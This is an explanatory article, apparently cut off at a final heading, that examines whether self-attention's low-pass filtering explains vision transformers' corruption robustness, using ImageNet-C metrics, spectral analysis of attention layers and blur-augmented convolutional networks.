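# Testing whether low-pass filtering explains the corruption robustness of vision transformers

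## The low-pass account and the test it invites

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a label such as "teapot". A convolutional network slides small learned filters across the image, while a vision transformer cuts the image into patches and mixes information among all of them at once. Both make more mistakes when a picture is grainy, foggy, out of focus or badly compressed. Corruption robustness is the ability to stay accurate despite such damage. In 2021, several groups reported that vision transformers are often more robust to corruption than convolutional networks.

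According to the low-pass account, vision transformers resist image corruptions because self-attention removes high-frequency signals. Self-attention, the core operation of a transformer, computes averages over image positions, and averaging removes rapid fluctuations, which make up much of image noise. But averaging takes little compute and doesn't require a transformer. If the account is right, adding blur layers to a convolutional network should make it about as robust as a transformer, without any attention.

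### Frequencies, filters and layers

Spatial frequency measures how fast values change from one position to the next. A row of pixels with brightness 6, 6, 6, 6 does not change, so it has frequency 0. The row 10, 2, 10, 2 is the same grey plus an alternation of +4 and −4, and that alternation has the highest frequency a row of pixels can hold. *How Do Vision Transformers Work?* (Park and Kim, 2022), the main source of the low-pass account, uses a scale from 0 to π, where π is this highest frequency. The Fourier transform splits any row or image into waves of different frequencies, each with its own amplitude. In a photograph, the low-frequency waves carry lighting and layout, while the high-frequency waves carry edges, texture and grain.

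A low-pass filter weakens the fast waves relative to the slow ones. The simplest examples are blurs. Replace every pixel by half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour, and 10, 2, 10, 2 becomes 6, 6, 6, 6. In general this blur multiplies a wave of frequency ω by

$$H(\omega)=\tfrac{1}{2}(1+\cos\omega),$$

which is 1 at frequency 0, one half at π/2 and 0 at π. If each pixel carries independent random noise, the blur cuts the variance of that noise to 37.5% of what it was. There is a price, because an edge such as 2, 2, 2, 10, 10, 10 softens to 2, 2, 4, 8, 10, 10.

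A convolution computes the same weighted sum at every position. The blur above is a convolution with weights ¼, ½, ¼. The filter with weights −1, 2, −1 is also a convolution, but it returns zero on a flat row and large values on an alternating one, so it is a high-pass filter. A convolutional network learns its weights during training, so it can learn either filter.

Self-attention is more constrained. The first layer of a transformer, its stem, turns each patch into a list of numbers, a token. An attention layer then derives a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ from each token and outputs

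$$z_i=\sum_j a_{ij}v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the length of the queries and keys. The weights $a_{ij}$ are all positive and add up to one for each token, so every output is a weighted average of values. The minus signs that a sharpening filter needs are missing. Unlike a fixed blur, though, the weights depend on the image.

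Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis*, turned this observation into a theorem. Let $A$ be any matrix of such weights and $z$ any signal over the tokens. Write DC for the constant part of a signal and HC for everything else. Then

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{\lVert \mathrm{HC}[A^t z]\rVert}{\lVert \mathrm{DC}[A^t z]\rVert}=0.$$

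If the averaging is repeated often enough, only a flat signal remains. But the theorem counts every frequency above zero as high, and it only describes endless repetition. An attention map in which each token puts 99% of its weight on itself satisfies the theorem but changes almost nothing in one layer. The decomposition in *Frequency-Aware Token Reduction for Efficient Vision Transformer* (2025) illustrates the same point, since any attention matrix equals a uniform average over all tokens plus a remainder that acts as a high-pass filter. A transformer block also adds the layer's input back to its output. If the learned values carry a negative sign, the sum is a token minus the average of its surroundings, which sharpens the signal. Park and Kim therefore caution that the theorem does not guarantee low-pass behaviour in whole blocks, so the amount of filtering in a trained transformer has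 to be measured.

Finally, most convolutional networks use downsampling, which reduces the resolution of their feature maps (the grids of values that layers pass on) in several steps. Keeping every second value of 10, 2, 10, 2 gives 10, 10 or 2, 2, depending on where the count starts. This error, in which a fast alternation becomes a false uniform brightness, is called aliasing. Anti-aliased downsampling blurs the values first and gives 6, 6. Richard Zhang's BlurPool layer of 2019 works this way. Park and Kim's smoothing layer averages neighbouring positions without changing the resolution.

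### ImageNet-C and mean corruption error

The standard yardstick comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They took the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and damaged them with 15 algorithms at five severities each. The result is ImageNet-C:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
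- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation and JPEG compression

Networks should not be trained on these corruptions, since the benchmark is meant to measure robustness to corruptions they have not seen. The benchmark is still used for current models. *DINOv3* (2025), which introduced a general-purpose vision model, reports the best ImageNet-C robustness among the models it compares.

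Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide each network's error by that of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. With $E_{s,c}$ for the error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error and its mean are

$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},\qquad \mathrm{mCE}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}_c .$$

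Corruption error and mCE are usually given as percentages, and lower is better. AlexNet's average error is 88.6% on Gaussian noise, 81.9% on fog and 56.5% on brightness. ResNet-50, the convolutional network that most of this literature uses as its baseline, has error rates of 70.9%, 54.1% and 32.2% on the same images. Dividing these by AlexNet's gives corruption errors of 80, 66 and 57, with a mean of 67.7. Over all 15 corruptions, ResNet-50's mCE is 76.7.

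Dividing by AlexNet's error gives more weight to corruptions on which that error is lower. Ten points less error on Gaussian noise lowers mCE by 0.75 points, while the same reduction on brightness lowers it by 1.18. The three noise types also make up only a fifth of the score, so a blur layer that cut the corruption error on each of them by 15 points and changed nothing else would lower mCE by just 3 points. Testing the low-pass account therefore requires the separate corruption errors as well as the mean.

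Clean error, the error on undamaged images, has to stand beside both. A network that classifies everything better will also classify damaged images better, with no special resistance to damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore define a second measure, Relative mCE, which subtracts clean error first:

$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s}(E_{s,c}-E_{\mathrm{clean}})}{\sum_{s}(E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{\mathrm{clean}})} .$$

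From AlexNet to ResNet-50, clean error fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and mCE from 100 to 76.7, but relative mCE rose from 100 to 105. Most of the apparent gain in robustness was therefore a gain in clean accuracy. Relative mCE can mislead too, because it improves when a change raises clean error and leaves error on corrupted images the same. Blur could have this effect because it removes detail.

The mCE figures in different papers are not always comparable, because some papers divide the error by their own baseline or do not divide it at all.

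### Which corruptions are high-frequency

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) measured the frequencies of common image corruptions, and later work relies on their results. Using CIFAR-10-C, a counterpart of ImageNet-C made from very small images, they subtracted each original image from its corrupted version, took the Fourier transform of the difference and averaged the amplitudes over a validation set. Fog and contrast changes are mostly low-frequency. Gaussian noise is spread evenly over all frequencies. It counts as high-frequency only relative to natural images, whose energy is concentrated at low frequencies, so the noise overwhelms the image's signal at high frequencies first. Shot and impulse noise behave much the same way.

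Later spectra broadly agree. *Robust Classification by Coupling Data Mollification with Label Smoothing* (2024) repeated the analysis with a related transform on another small-image benchmark, and found noise uniform across frequencies and weather corruptions mostly low-frequency. These frequency labels are loose, however. *Neural Image Compression* (2023) warns that a corruption labelled "high" has substantial high-frequency content but may have other content too. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) plots fog on a logarithmic scale, which shows energy at higher frequencies that a linear plot hides.

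Blur corruptions need separate treatment. The difference between a sharp image and its blurred copy is mostly high-frequency, so blur falls on the high-frequency side of the map. But blur removes fine detail and adds nothing that a filter could remove. A network can still handle blur better if it has learned not to rely on fine detail.

Yin and colleagues also ran a close version of this test. They put a low-pass filter in front of a ResNet-50, trained the two together and measured accuracy on 12 of the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions.

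| Images | Plain ResNet-50 (% correct) | With low-pass front end (% correct) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.23 | 70.82 | −5.41 |
| Gaussian noise | 44.92 | 48.97 | +4.05 |
| Shot noise | 42.94 | 48.94 | +6.00 |
| Impulse noise | 42.10 | 47.36 | +5.26 |
| Frosted glass blur | 41.87 | 60.00 | +18.13 |
| Contrast | 44.49 | 34.73 | −9.76 |
| Fog | 57.15 | 40.31 | −16.84 |

The changes in accuracy go in the direction the frequency map suggests, but their sizes support the low-pass account less well. The filter keeps a square of 45 by 45 frequencies, about 4% of those in an image of the usual 224 by 224 pixels, so it removes roughly 96% of the energy of noise spread evenly across frequencies. Yet accuracy on Gaussian noise rose by only four points, while training the same network on noisy images, with no filter, raised it by almost 25, to 69.56%. The remaining noise may still do so much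 harm because, as Yin and colleagues found, an ordinarily trained network is sensitive to added waves at all but the lowest frequencies.

Smoothing inside the network gives a similar pattern. Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, added a training penalty on differences between neighbouring values in the first convolutional feature maps. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, mean error under corruption fell from 40.9% to 35.9%, but clean error rose from 11.8% to 14.8%. The penalised network did better on every corruption that affects high frequencies and worse on brightness, contrast and fog. This is only supporting evidence, because the penalty changes what the filters learn rather than adding a blur layer.

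Removing noise from an image before classifying it can make a model less robust to corruption. When Hendrycks and Dietterich applied a standard denoising algorithm to the input of a ResNet-50, mCE rose from 76.7 to 82.1. They suspect the algorithm erased subtle detail from images that had no noise.

Frequency also predicts robustness less well for low-frequency corruptions. Yin and colleagues trained a network on artificial noise with the same average spectrum as fog, and accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. Training on noise that matches a corruption's average spectrum therefore does not always make a network robust to that corruption.

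### How the account arose

In the spring of 2021, *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli et al., 2021) found vision transformers at least as robust as ResNets on a broad range of perturbations when pretrained on enough data. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer et al., 2021), from the same spring, reported a lower mCE for DeiT-S, a small transformer, than for a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, a method that mixes several distorted copies of each training image. It also found that both kinds of network were more vulnerable when trained without augmentation. The training recipe (augmentation, optimiser, schedule and regularisation) may therefore explain some of the transformers' robustness.

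*On the Adversarial Robustness of Visual Transformers* (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) brought frequency into the discussion. It found that transformers are less sensitive than convolutional networks to high-frequency adversarial perturbations. Unlike random camera noise, these are small changes that an attacker computes to fool a particular network. Shao and colleagues attributed the difference to transformers learning features with less low-level information, not to filtering by attention. A follow-up on adversarial examples, *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025), again links the weakness of convolutional networks to middle and high frequencies and that of transformers to low and middle frequencies.

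Park and Kim connected the low-pass account to attention. They cited Shao and colleagues for robustness to high-frequency noise, then tested random noise in narrow frequency bands and found that a ResNet was vulnerable to high-frequency noise and a transformer to low-frequency noise. They described attention as a trainable form of spatial smoothing, because it averages feature maps with positive weights, and related it to the blur that Zhang had added to convolutional networks. They concluded that attention layers are low-pass filters and convolutions are high-pass filters. However, they attribute the benefit of smoothing to more than noise removal. They argue that averaging neighbouring positions works like averaging the predictions of several networks, and that it also flattens the loss landscape, so that small changes in the weights do less damage. Adding blur to a convolutional network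 could therefore make it more robust even if the low-pass account were false.

Early evidence already complicated the low-pass account. Paul and Chen (2021), in *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, tested models' sensitivity to perturbations of different frequencies. A baseline ResNet-50 failed at high frequencies, but the transformer and BiT, a convolutional network with very large-scale pretraining, did not. Evidently, a model can withstand high-frequency perturbations without attention.

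Bucarelli, Wani and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to models that answer questions about pictures in *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter*. High-frequency corruptions changed the answers least in three of their four runs, which they take as a challenge to the older view that fine-grained noise is especially hard for vision models. A supporter of the low-pass account would expect that result from any attention-based model. Because the comparison did not include a convolutional network, the result does not favour either reading.

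### Three premises and their predictions

The low-pass account joins three claims, and each could fail while the others hold.

1. Self-attention removes high frequencies from the feature maps of a trained transformer.
2. This removal protects the prediction from corruption.
3. The removal accounts for the difference in robustness between transformers and convolutional networks.

The claim that attention removes high frequencies has to be tested in transformers, because a blurred convolutional network cannot confirm it. The amount that attention filters also sets how much the blur should filter. Researchers track filtering by Δ log amplitude, the log amplitude of a feature map at frequency π minus that at frequency 0, and a fall across a layer means low-pass behaviour. Blur layers should produce about as large a fall as attention layers do, and it should persist through the convolutions that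 follow, which may amplify high frequencies again. If attention filters very little, a blurred network may still be robust, but its robustness will not help explain why transformers are robust.

If blur protects the prediction by removing high-frequency noise, it should help most on Gaussian, shot and impulse noise. It should help little on fog and contrast, and may well hurt, as it did for Yin and colleagues. Equal gains on noise and fog would point to some other cause, such as better clean accuracy or the voting effect that Park and Kim describe. Gains on blur corruptions are weak evidence either way, because these corruptions add no noise to remove and the gains can come from learning to ignore detail. Stronger blur should increase resistance to noise until losing detail hurts accuracy more than removing noise helps it.

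If blur works purely by filtering, it should also help more against noise when applied early than when applied late. Noise is most recognisable in the image and the earliest feature maps. Deeper in the network, nonlinear layers and coarse downsampling have already turned part of it into low-frequency error that later blur can't remove. Park and Kim report that smoothing layers near the output significantly improve predictive performance, which fits the voting account better.

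The most demanding claim is that low-pass filtering explains the difference in robustness between the two designs. For this to hold, blur must bring the convolutional network most of the way to the transformer, with the same training recipe and similar clean error. The share of the gap closed can be measured as the fall in mCE that blur gives the convolutional network, divided by the original mCE gap to the transformer. If a convolutional network scores 76, a transformer 60 and the blurred network 72, blur has closed 4 of 16 points, or 25%. The two models' errors on individual corruptions should converge too. If a transformer leads on fog and contrast, the removal of high frequencies is unlikely to explain that part of its lead, even if blur helps greatly on noise.

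## Measuring whether self-attention removes high frequencies

Park and Kim tested whether attention removes high frequencies in practice by recording the feature maps of trained networks and tracking their spectrum from layer to layer.

### Δ log amplitude across layers

A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches 16 pixels wide, gives a grid of 14 by 14 tokens. The numbers at one place in every token's list form a channel, which is a small image of 14 by 14 values. Two parts of a transformer block can change the spectrum of these channels. Attention mixes the tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network, processes every token separately. The measurement runs as follows:

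1. Run the test images through the trained network and record the feature map after every attention layer and every MLP.
2. Take the two-dimensional Fourier transform of each channel and average the amplitudes over the channels.
3. Read the amplitudes along half a diagonal of the spectrum, from frequency 0 at the centre to π at the boundary, and compute

$$\Delta=\log|F(\pi)|-\log|F(0)|.$$

4. Subtract the value before a layer from the value after it.

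Suppose the amplitude is 100 at frequency 0 and 5 at π. With natural logarithms, Δ log amplitude is −3.0. If attention halves the amplitude at π and does not change the other amplitudes, Δ log amplitude falls to −3.7.

In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, attention layers "almost always" lowered Δ log amplitude and MLPs raised it. The convolutions of a ResNet also raised it. Park and Kim saw the same general pattern in PiT, a transformer that reduces its token grid in stages, and in Swin, which computes attention only within small windows. They also measured how much the feature maps vary from position to position, a measure that includes every frequency above 0. Attention mostly reduced this variance, while MLPs and convolutions increased it. The exception was the third stage of Swin, where attention suppressed the variance at the beginning of the stage but not at the end.

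The early attention layers of the vision transformer raised Δ log amplitude, as convolutions do. This fits poorly with the low-pass account, since filtering should remove noise best in the earliest layers. Most of the filtering happens in later attention layers, which alternate with MLPs that partly undo it.

Δ log amplitude is also limited as a measure of noise removal. In the example above, the value would also have fallen to −3.7 if attention had doubled the amplitude at frequency 0 and left the amplitude at π unchanged, even though no high-frequency amplitude would have been lost. In addition, the high frequencies in the feature map of a clean photograph come from edges and texture. Measuring what happens to noise would require subtracting the feature map of the clean image from that of its noisy copy and tracking the spectrum of the difference.

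Still, this contrast has become the usual way to describe attention and convolution layers. *Spectral-Adaptive Modulation Networks for Visual Perception* (2025) repeats it, but notes that the evidence on convolutions comes mostly from noise tests and the spectra of trained models, with little theory. There is a theorem for attention, but it covers less than its usual summary suggests.

### The softmax theorem and a two-token example

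Wang and colleagues prove that repeatedly applying a softmax matrix to a signal leaves only a constant signal in the limit. Each row of the matrix sums to one, so a constant signal passes through unchanged. All the entries are positive, so by the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a standard result on positive matrices, the non-constant part of any signal shrinks toward zero. The same holds for a chain of different softmax matrices, such as those in successive layers.

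Only the mean over all tokens counts as low frequency, so 195 of the 196 frequencies in a 14 by 14 grid of tokens count as high. A slow fade from bright sky to dark ground is high frequency by this definition, just like an alternation between neighbouring patches. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect attention to remove fast variation before slow variation.

With two tokens there is only a mean and a difference, so the arithmetic is easy to follow. Take the attention matrix

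$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix}$$

and the token values 10 and 2. One application gives 9.2 and 2.8. The mean stays at 6, while the difference shrinks from 8 to 6.4, which is a factor of 0.8. After ten applications the difference is about 0.9, and it keeps falling towards zero.

With more tokens, a single application can do the reverse. Suppose four tokens hold the values 0, 1, 1, 1, and the second attends almost entirely to the first while the others attend almost entirely to themselves. The output is close to 0, 0, 1, 1. The ratio of the non-constant part to the constant part rises from 0.58 to about 1, so the layer has sharpened the signal by Wang and colleagues' measure. But the amplitude at frequency π falls from 1 to nearly 0, so Δ log amplitude would show strong smoothing.

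Wang and colleagues do give a bound for one layer. Let $n$ be the number of tokens, $\alpha$ the largest absolute attention score before the softmax and $W_V$ the matrix that turns tokens into values. With HC for the non-constant part, as before,

$$\lVert \mathrm{HC}[AXW_V]\rVert_F\le\sqrt{\frac{n\,e^{2\alpha}}{e^{2\alpha}+n-1}}\;\lVert W_V\rVert_2\,\lVert \mathrm{HC}[X]\rVert_F .$$

The square root is at least 1. For 196 tokens and $\alpha=1$ it is about 2.7, so the norm of $W_V$ must be below about 0.37 for the bound to guarantee that the non-constant part shrinks. For trained networks, the bound therefore often doesn't establish whether a given layer smooths at all.

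### Residual connections and the sign of the values

The residual connection, which adds a block's input back to its output, can weaken or reverse this smoothing. In the two-token example, if each token's value is the token multiplied by a number $h$, the block multiplies the mean by $1+h$ and the difference by $1+0.8h$.

| Block | Mean multiplied by | Difference multiplied by | Change in their ratio |
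|---|---|---|---|
| Attention alone, h = 1 | 1 | 0.8 | × 0.80 |
| With residual, h = 1 | 2 | 1.8 | × 0.90 |
| With residual, h = 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.08 | × 0.98 |
| With residual, h = −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | × 1.20 |
| With residual, h = −1 | 0 | 0.2 | only the difference remains |

For $h=-1$, the tokens 10 and 2 become 0.8 and −0.8. Their mean is now zero and a fifth of their difference remains, so the block is a high-pass filter even though its attention matrix satisfies the theorem. Even a positive $h$ may smooth very little. At $h=0.1$, the difference shrinks by only 2% relative to the mean.

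Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024), in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, worked out the general case. Real values come from a matrix instead of a single number, so the role of $h$ passes to the eigenvalues $\lambda^H$ of the combined value and output weights. If $\lambda^A$ stands for the eigenvalues of the attention matrix, a block multiplies its patterns by

$$1+\lambda^H\lambda^A .$$

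The attention matrix always has an eigenvalue of 1, which belongs to the constant pattern, and its other eigenvalues are all smaller in absolute value. If every $\lambda^H$ is positive, the constant pattern grows fastest and the tokens converge to the same vector. If every $\lambda^H$ lies between −1 and 0, another pattern dominates and the tokens stay different. Without the residual connection, the tokens always converge.

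Wang and colleagues had also considered residual connections and MLPs, and argued that both amplify low and high frequencies by the same factor, so the high ones inevitably become diluted with depth. However, their argument relies on upper bounds that contain the norms of the weight matrices, and a norm does not depend on sign. Dovonon and colleagues have the better argument on this point, because values of 1 and −1 have the same norm but push the two-token block in opposite directions. Choi, Wi and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Convolutions Enrich the Self-Attention in Transformers!*, reached a compatible result by treating tokens as the nodes of a graph. They studied filters of the form $w_0I+w_1A+w_KA^K$, where $I$ leaves the signal unchanged. Such a filter is low-pass if all three coefficients are positive and sum to one, and it can be high-pass if their signs alternate.

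The analysis by Dovonon and colleagues assumes the same attention matrix and weights in every layer, leaves out MLPs and layer normalisation (which rescales each token to a standard size), and describes only what happens as depth goes to infinity. Because of these limitations, they also measured trained models. The table gives the change in the ratio of non-constant to constant signal for each type of layer.

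| Model | Training images | Attention | MLP | Layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Ti | CIFAR-100 | −0.165 | +0.425 | −0.073 |
| ViT-S | ImageNet | −0.123 | +0.175 | −0.126 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | −0.535 | +0.061 | +0.157 |
| DeiT-B | ImageNet | −0.961 | +0.258 | +0.338 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet | +0.008 | +0.624 | −0.364 |
| DeiT3-L | ImageNet | −1.012 | −0.604 | +0.811 |

Attention lowered the ratio in five of the six models and left it almost unchanged in ViT-L. MLPs raised it in five. This agrees well with Park and Kim, even though the ratio covers all frequencies above 0 and their measure covers only π. The four pretrained ImageNet models that Dovonon and colleagues tracked became smoother over the whole depth of the network. The small model for CIFAR-100, a dataset of very small images, became less smooth with depth, and its MLPs added more high-frequency signal than its attention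 layers removed.

Dovonon and colleagues also trained models whose $\lambda^H$ they forced to be negative or positive. On CIFAR-100, the ratio in the attention layers rose by 0.418 with negative eigenvalues and fell by 0.121 with positive ones, as the theory predicts. On ImageNet, it instead fell by 0.048 with negative eigenvalues and rose by 0.043 with positive ones. Dovonon and colleagues suggest that layer normalisation causes this reversal, because a negative weight there flips the sign of the input to attention but not of the residual connection.

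In measurements of trained ImageNet models, attention tends to reduce high frequencies, but this doesn't follow from the softmax. A measurement used to choose the blur strength for a convolutional network should include the residual connection, because the next layer receives the sum of the attention output and the residual input.

### Frequency across tokens and frequency across pixels

All these measurements concern variation between tokens, whereas camera noise varies from pixel to pixel, mostly within a patch. Frequencies across tokens do not correspond in any simple way to frequencies across pixels.

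The first layer of a transformer computes weighted sums of the 16 pixels along each row of a patch (and of the 16 rows). Feed it a wave of pixel frequency $\omega$, written $e^{i\omega m}$ at pixel $m$. Patch number $t$ starts at pixel $16t$, so with weights $w_m$ its token receives

$$\sum_{m=0}^{15}w_m\,e^{i\omega(16t+m)}=W(\omega)\,e^{i(16\omega)t}.$$

From token to token, the wave therefore has frequency $16\omega$, wrapped back into the range from −π to π. The factor $W(\omega)$ is how strongly the patch embedding passes the wave, and a learned embedding may already remove some noise. Waves slower than π/16, which take more than 32 pixels to repeat, keep their order from slow to fast across tokens, but faster ones are aliased. The fastest pixel wave, which alternates at every pixel, looks the same in every patch and so adds the same amount to every token. Its frequency across tokens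 is therefore 0, and an attention matrix passes it on in full.

If pixel noise is independent, the noise in one patch is unrelated to the noise in the next, so it spreads evenly over all token frequencies, and averaging over tokens reduces it. If a token attends to the others with weights $a_j$, the variance of the noise in its output is $\sum_j a_j^2$ times the variance in each value, provided the noise doesn't change the weights. Equal weights on 196 tokens cut the variance to 0.5%, while a token that puts 99% of its weight on itself keeps 98% of it. Averaging leaves most of the effect of fog, because fog changes slowly over many patches.

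This version of the low-pass account is easier to defend than the usual one. Attention can reduce pixel noise because the noise is unrelated from patch to patch, not because it is fine-grained. So a network whose attention smooths strongly across tokens may still detect fine detail.

Kitessa and Zhao (2026), in *Beyond Compression*, provide evidence on that last point. They used only images that had not been corrupted or attacked. For each image, they computed the share of its energy in each of 12 bands of pixel frequency. They then fitted linear probes, which are simple regressions, to predict these shares from a model's internal representation. They tested two versions of CLIP, which learns from images paired with text, and DINOv2, which learns from images alone. The table gives the correlation between predicted and true shares on ImageNet, averaged over the bands.

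| Model | Stem | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.331 | 0.714 | 0.520 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.260 | 0.761 | 0.568 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 0.375 | 0.754 | 0.595 |

Every band became easier to read up to the middle layer, and afterwards readability declined about equally across the spectrum. If the layers steadily erased fine detail, the high bands should have become harder to read with depth while the low bands stayed readable. In DINOv2, the middle-layer probe received only the average of all patch tokens, the one component that survives endless smoothing in Wang and colleagues' theorem, and that average still carried information about the finest pixel detail.

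The low scores at the stem are harder to interpret. Kitessa and Zhao regard them as consistent with a low-pass patch embedding, but a linear probe would do poorly there even if the embedding lost nothing, because the stem is linear and band energy is a squared quantity. The probes also predict only how much fine detail an image has, without reconstructing the detail itself.

### Noise in narrow frequency bands

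Feature maps alone cannot settle whether filtering protects the prediction, which is why Park and Kim also measured the fall in accuracy under narrow-band noise. With $x_0$ for the clean image, $\delta$ for random noise, $\mathcal F$ for the Fourier transform and $M_f$ for a mask that keeps only the frequencies around $f$, the test image is

$$x_{\text{noise}}=x_0+\mathcal F^{-1}\big(\mathcal F(\delta)\odot M_f\big).$$

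The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The window was 0.1π wide, so ten bands cover the range from 0 to π.

The vision transformer resisted high-frequency noise better than the ResNet, as the low-pass account predicts. That account does not explain the transformer's weakness to low-frequency noise, because letting low frequencies pass would not make them more harmful. Park and Kim infer that each network is vulnerable at the frequencies it uses for information. They connect this to transformers relying more on shape, which low frequencies carry, and convolutional networks relying more on texture, which high frequencies carry. This explanation would work even if attention did no filtering, because a network that has learned to ignore texture will also ignore much of the noise that disturbs texture.

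Patches make the test even less direct. With 16-pixel patches, a band of pixel frequencies 0.1π wide, whether low or high, spreads over a range of 1.6π across tokens, which is four fifths of the range the token grid can represent. Noise from different bands therefore reaches attention with similar token spectra, and differs mainly in strength and in the channels it disturbs. The test measures the frequency sensitivity of the whole network, including the effects of its patch embedding and training, and doesn't show how much of that sensitivity comes from attention.

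A repeat of the test should also equalise the strength of the noise across bands. If the mask is a ring, the band from 0.9π to π contains 19 times as many frequencies as the disc from 0 to 0.1π, and so 19 times as much energy from white noise. This doesn't affect a comparison of two networks within one band, but it distorts the shape of each network's curve. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) avoided the problem by giving the noise in every band the same variance. It tested two sizes of InternVL3, a model that answers questions about images, first measuring their sensitivity to patterns of each frequency and then adding the noise. Accuracy fell most when the noise was at the frequencies where sensitivity was highest. The noise, which the paper calls "adversarial", is random Gaussian noise that does not depend on the model under test. The result fits the view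 that networks are most vulnerable to noise at the frequencies they are most sensitive to, whatever the reason for the sensitivity.

Training alone can change a convolutional network's sensitivity to high-frequency noise. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) trained a ResNet-34 on ordinary photographs while also training it to match the predictions of a teacher, a second ResNet-34 that had learned from an event camera. Event cameras record only changes in brightness, so they respond mostly to edges. The student withstood band-limited random noise better than an ordinary ResNet-34, especially at high frequencies, although its clean accuracy fell from 73.9% to 69.7%. It had no attention layers or added blur. Kihara and colleagues inspected its first-layer filters and concluded that they pick out edges and do more than smooth the input.

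This weakens the inference from Park and Kim's noise test. A ResNet's weakness to high-frequency noise depends partly on the features it has learned to use, so a transformer's resistance may too. Resistance to high-frequency noise also did not always come with resistance to ordinary corruptions. At high severity, the student kept more of its accuracy than the baseline under JPEG compression but less under pixelation.

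### Adversarial perturbations and ordinary corruptions

Adversarial attacks provide some of the newer evidence that convolutional networks and transformers differ. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* computed adversarial perturbations for networks trained on small images, then removed the higher frequencies from the attacked images. As the filter let more frequencies through, the accuracy of convolutional networks on attacked CIFAR-10 images rose to about 40% and then fell to zero. When only the lowest frequencies remained, convolutional networks had nearly the same accuracy on attacked and clean images, while transformers already showed a gap of 10 to 20 points.

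The pattern resembles the one Park and Kim found with random noise, but it is less relevant to ImageNet-C. The spectrum of an attack depends on where one network is easiest to fool, whereas fog and sensor noise are the same for every network. A transformer that is vulnerable to low-frequency attacks could still do better than a ResNet in fog. The low-pass account also doesn't cover optimised perturbations.

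For ordinary corruptions, the most detailed recent measurements come from Bucarelli and colleagues, who tested vision-language models with 21 types of image damage, or 78 variants counting severity and direction. They computed the Fourier transform of the attention map from the words of a question to the patches of an image, and found that the highest frequency band held only 3–5% of the total. They also measured how far each kind of damage shifted the log-probability of the right answer. In the larger of their two Qwen3-VL models, on questions about photographs, the average shift was 0.20 for high-frequency damage and 1.13 for low-frequency damage. In the smaller model, on computer-generated scenes, high-frequency damage had the larger effect, with an average shift of 1.30 compared with 1.03 for low-frequency damage.

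These numbers are weak evidence about whether self-attention filters out high frequencies. The attention measured runs from text to image, after the vision part of the model has finished. Only about 4% of the test cases involved high-frequency corruption, and the comparison does not match its strength to that of the other corruptions. Bucarelli and colleagues also multiply the spectra of the attention map and the corruption band by band, although the top band describes alternation between patches in the first and between pixels in the second. The resulting overlap had a correlation of 0.26 to 0.42 with the shift in the answer. When they measured the corruption in the model's visual features instead, the correlations were negative (−0.31 to −0.38), and they became positive again only when the calculation kept the direction of each wave.

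Amplitude spectra miss some failures. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) moved, cropped, scaled and rotated images before showing them to vision-language models. A cyclic shift, in which whatever leaves one side of the image returns on the other, changes the phases of the image's Fourier components but not their amplitudes. Such shifts still changed 6.2% of a small Qwen3-VL model's answers. Wani and colleagues attribute such failures to a mismatch between coarse and fine information and argue that reliance on low frequencies is not enough to explain them.

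A result in Park and Kim's paper links the amount of averaging in attention more directly to robustness against ordinary corruptions. On CIFAR-100, they restricted attention to windows of 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 tokens. The two models had similar error rates on clean images, but the one with the larger window was significantly more robust on CIFAR-100-C, the corrupted version of the dataset. A supporter of the low-pass account would expect this, because a larger window lets attention average over more tokens. Park and Kim's voting explanation predicts the same result, and only the errors on each type of corruption could distinguish the two explanations.

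## Building convolutional networks with blur

BlurPool and smoothing layers are the two main ways to build blur into a convolutional network. BlurPool was designed to keep predictions stable when an image shifts by a few pixels, and smoothing layers were designed to replace ensembles of networks, which take a lot of computation. Because neither was designed to test whether low-pass filtering explains robustness, both need some adjustment before they can be used for that purpose.

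### How BlurPool changes a downsampling layer

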